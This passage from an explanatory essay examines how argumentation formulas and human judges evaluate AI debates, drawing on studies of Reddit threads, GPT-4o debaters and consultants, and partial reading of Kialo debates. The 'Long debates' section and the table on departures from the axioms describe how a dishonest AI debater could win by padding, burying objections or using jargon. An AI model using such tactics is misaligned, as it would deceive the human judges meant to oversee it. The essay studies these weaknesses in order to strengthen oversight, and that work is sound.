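The people weighing the arguments in those debates were also taking part in them, whereas an AI debate has a separate judge. Oluokun, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024) tried to model such a judge in *Predicting Human Judgement in Online Debates with Argumentation*. Their data came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model labelled each comment as supporting or attacking the one it replied to, or as unrelated. A formula then scored the root claim, that the original poster was not at fault.

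They ran four formulas on the same graphs, including QuAD and the version of the Euler-based formula that uses 2ᴱ. Every argument in a thread started with the same base score in one condition, while comments with more upvotes started with higher base scores in the other. The accuracies below are calculated from the published precision and recall on 165 test threads.

| Formula | Equal base scores | Base scores from upvotes |
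|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 81% | 81% |
| Quadratic energy | 78% | 80% |
| QuAD | 72% | 80% |
| Euler-based | 68% | 81% |

The choice of formula made a difference of 13 percentage points when base scores were equal, but hardly any when they were based on upvotes. That fits Qnt-Arg, where better scores improved the verdicts more than extra layers of argument did.

Oluokun and colleagues suggest that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy were more stable because of the axioms they satisfy, including strict Franklin. But DF-QuAD violates Franklin at ordinary scores, so strict Franklin can't be the reason. Oluokun and colleagues also mention a more plausible explanation, which is that both formulas can move an argument from any base score to almost any strength, whereas the Euler-based formula cannot. However, they tuned the base scores separately for each formula, so the comparison does not isolate the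 effect of this property.

The labels are a bigger problem. The forum's official verdict is the one stated in the most upvoted top-level comment, which is usually in the graph. In the second condition, that comment's upvotes also give it a high base score, which is a strong clue to the answer. The experiment shows that a formula can recover a crowd's verdict from a discussion that already contains it. A judge in an AI debate has no such clue, and the facts about the bridge don't depend on upvotes.

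### Judges who already have an opinion

Experiments with human judges of AI debates can compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. In 2023 and 2024, these experiments mostly used reading-comprehension questions about stories the judges had not read, so the judges had little reason to favour either answer. Rahman and colleagues instead chose 68 judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims with known answers based on scientific articles.

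In 448 sessions, judges questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides. In another 448, they questioned a single GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the true answer half the time. The table shows how often judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultant | After consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
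| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. For the sceptical judges, debate's advantage over the consultant was not statistically significant.

The value of an opponent is clearest for judges who start with the right answer. When a lone consultant argued for the false answer, 60% of the mainstream judges who had been right changed their minds. In a debate, where an opponent could reply to the case for the false answer, only about 13% did. This is strong evidence that an honest opponent protects judges from being persuaded of a false answer, at least with debaters of GPT-4o's ability, though these debaters had not been trained to deceive.

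A judge's opinion before the debate works somewhat like the root claim's base score. Judges who started with low confidence in the wrong answer switched to the right one in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who started with high confidence. Similarly, in DF-QuAD, the higher a false claim's base score, the more the attack on it must exceed its support to defeat it.

But confidence did not work like a base score for judges who were right before the debate. A high base score should protect a true claim too, yet 13% of highly confident judges switched from right to wrong after a debate, about the same as the 12% of judges with low confidence. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

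Judges' confidence would also be an unreliable source of base scores. Judges who reported more than 80% confidence were right much less than 80% of the time. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so even after debate, judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

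After debates, language models given a judge's background and beliefs to imitate reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for models without such a description.

### Long debates that nobody finishes

A formula counts every argument in the graph, but a human judge may stop reading partway through. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, simulated this without human participants, using 2,959 debates from Kialo, a website for structured debates. They compared the scores a reader would reach after reading part of a debate in a given order with the scores for the whole debate.

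Reading in chronological order gave poor results. After about 11% of a debate, 62% of the arguments read supported the main claim, probably because the person who starts a debate often adds arguments for their own view first. The best method was to read the direct replies to the main claim before the replies beneath them, alternating between the strongest remaining argument for and the strongest against. A reader who did this could correctly rank the main claim and its direct replies after reading 17% to 50% of the debate, depending on the formula.

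DF-QuAD was more sensitive to partial reading than the other two formulas. It gives one strong argument so much weight that missing it changes the score a lot, though the same property helps it against padding.

In the bridge debate, a judge who reads a hundred assurances in order may never reach the wind-load objection. A dishonest debater can therefore win by padding, even when the human judge would have given the objection full weight if they had read it. Alternating the two sides' best arguments would put the objection on the first page, but someone would have to decide which arguments are best, and the dishonest debater would try to influence that choice.

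### Which departures help a dishonest debater

| What people do | Relation to the axioms | Effect on a dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Let unrelated remarks change a ranking | Violates independence | Helps, because irrelevant remarks cost nothing to make |
| Judge arguments by what they already believe | Allowed, if the beliefs enter as base scores | Helps if the judge already favours the false answer, and hurts otherwise |
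| Doubt claims that nobody has answered | Violates maximality but not stability | Hurts, because bare assertions earn less |
| Leave refuted arguments a lot of credit | Allowed by the twelve principles, but not by DF-QuAD | Helps a debater who relies on refuted claims, but protects honest arguments from false rebuttals |
| Stop reading before the end | Outside the axioms, which assume a complete graph | Helps whoever can bury the other side's best argument |
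| Respond to length and jargon | Violates equivalence if the scores should be equal | Helps the debater more willing to use them |

The evidence for the last row comes from Liu and colleagues' experiment with rewritten debates. An honest debater could use the same devices, but then the judge would be choosing between two styles, and arguing for the truth would be less of an advantage.

People doubt some claims even when no one has answered them, and this is probably the most useful way they depart from the axioms. In the bridge debate, a reader who knows that steel grade has little to do with wind can give the assurance about steel almost no weight. A formula can do this only if whoever sets the base scores knows this too.

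### Human error or missing information?

When a person's rating conflicts with an axiom, the person may be mistaken or may be using information that the graph leaves out. Both happen, and which is more likely depends on the axiom.

Error is the better explanation for violations of independence, because it is hard to think of a good reason for an unconnected remark to reverse the ranking of two other arguments. The results from the Belgrade students also support this explanation. In the graph group, people who followed one principle tended to follow the others, and this general tendency had a correlation of 0.34 with scores on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers.

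However, the tutorial and the graph may also have shown participants what the researchers wanted. People who are good at such puzzles are probably good at working out the rules of an unfamiliar exercise, whether or not those rules lead to better judgements.

Missing information better explains the results for maximality and anonymity between tasks. People had reasons to trust some speakers more than others, but the experiments didn't let them record this as base scores. The low ratings for the bare claim about rain may have the same cause.

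Reinstatement remains the hardest case. People who believe the reply about cumulus clouds have little reason to keep believing the objection, but people who only half believe the reply can reasonably give the objection some credit. We cannot tell from strength ratings which is happening, because the ratings mix how good an argument is with whether its conclusion is true.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against using results like these to choose axioms. People are bad at reasoning with probabilities, but nobody takes this as a reason to change probability theory. The researchers still want a theory of argument to use concepts that people find natural, so that following it isn't too difficult. This matters for AI debates because a judge who can't understand why a formula produced its result can't tell when to overrule it.

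To find out which explanation matters more for verdicts, researchers would have to compare both judges' verdicts and computed verdicts with the truth. They could rerun debates like those of Rahman and colleagues and ask each judge to rate the individual arguments, mark the links between them and give an overall verdict. A formula could then compute a second verdict from the judge's ratings and links. If the computed verdict were right more often, that would suggest that people lose accuracy when they combine arguments. If the judge's own verdict were right more often, the graph of ratings and links would be missing something the judge knew.
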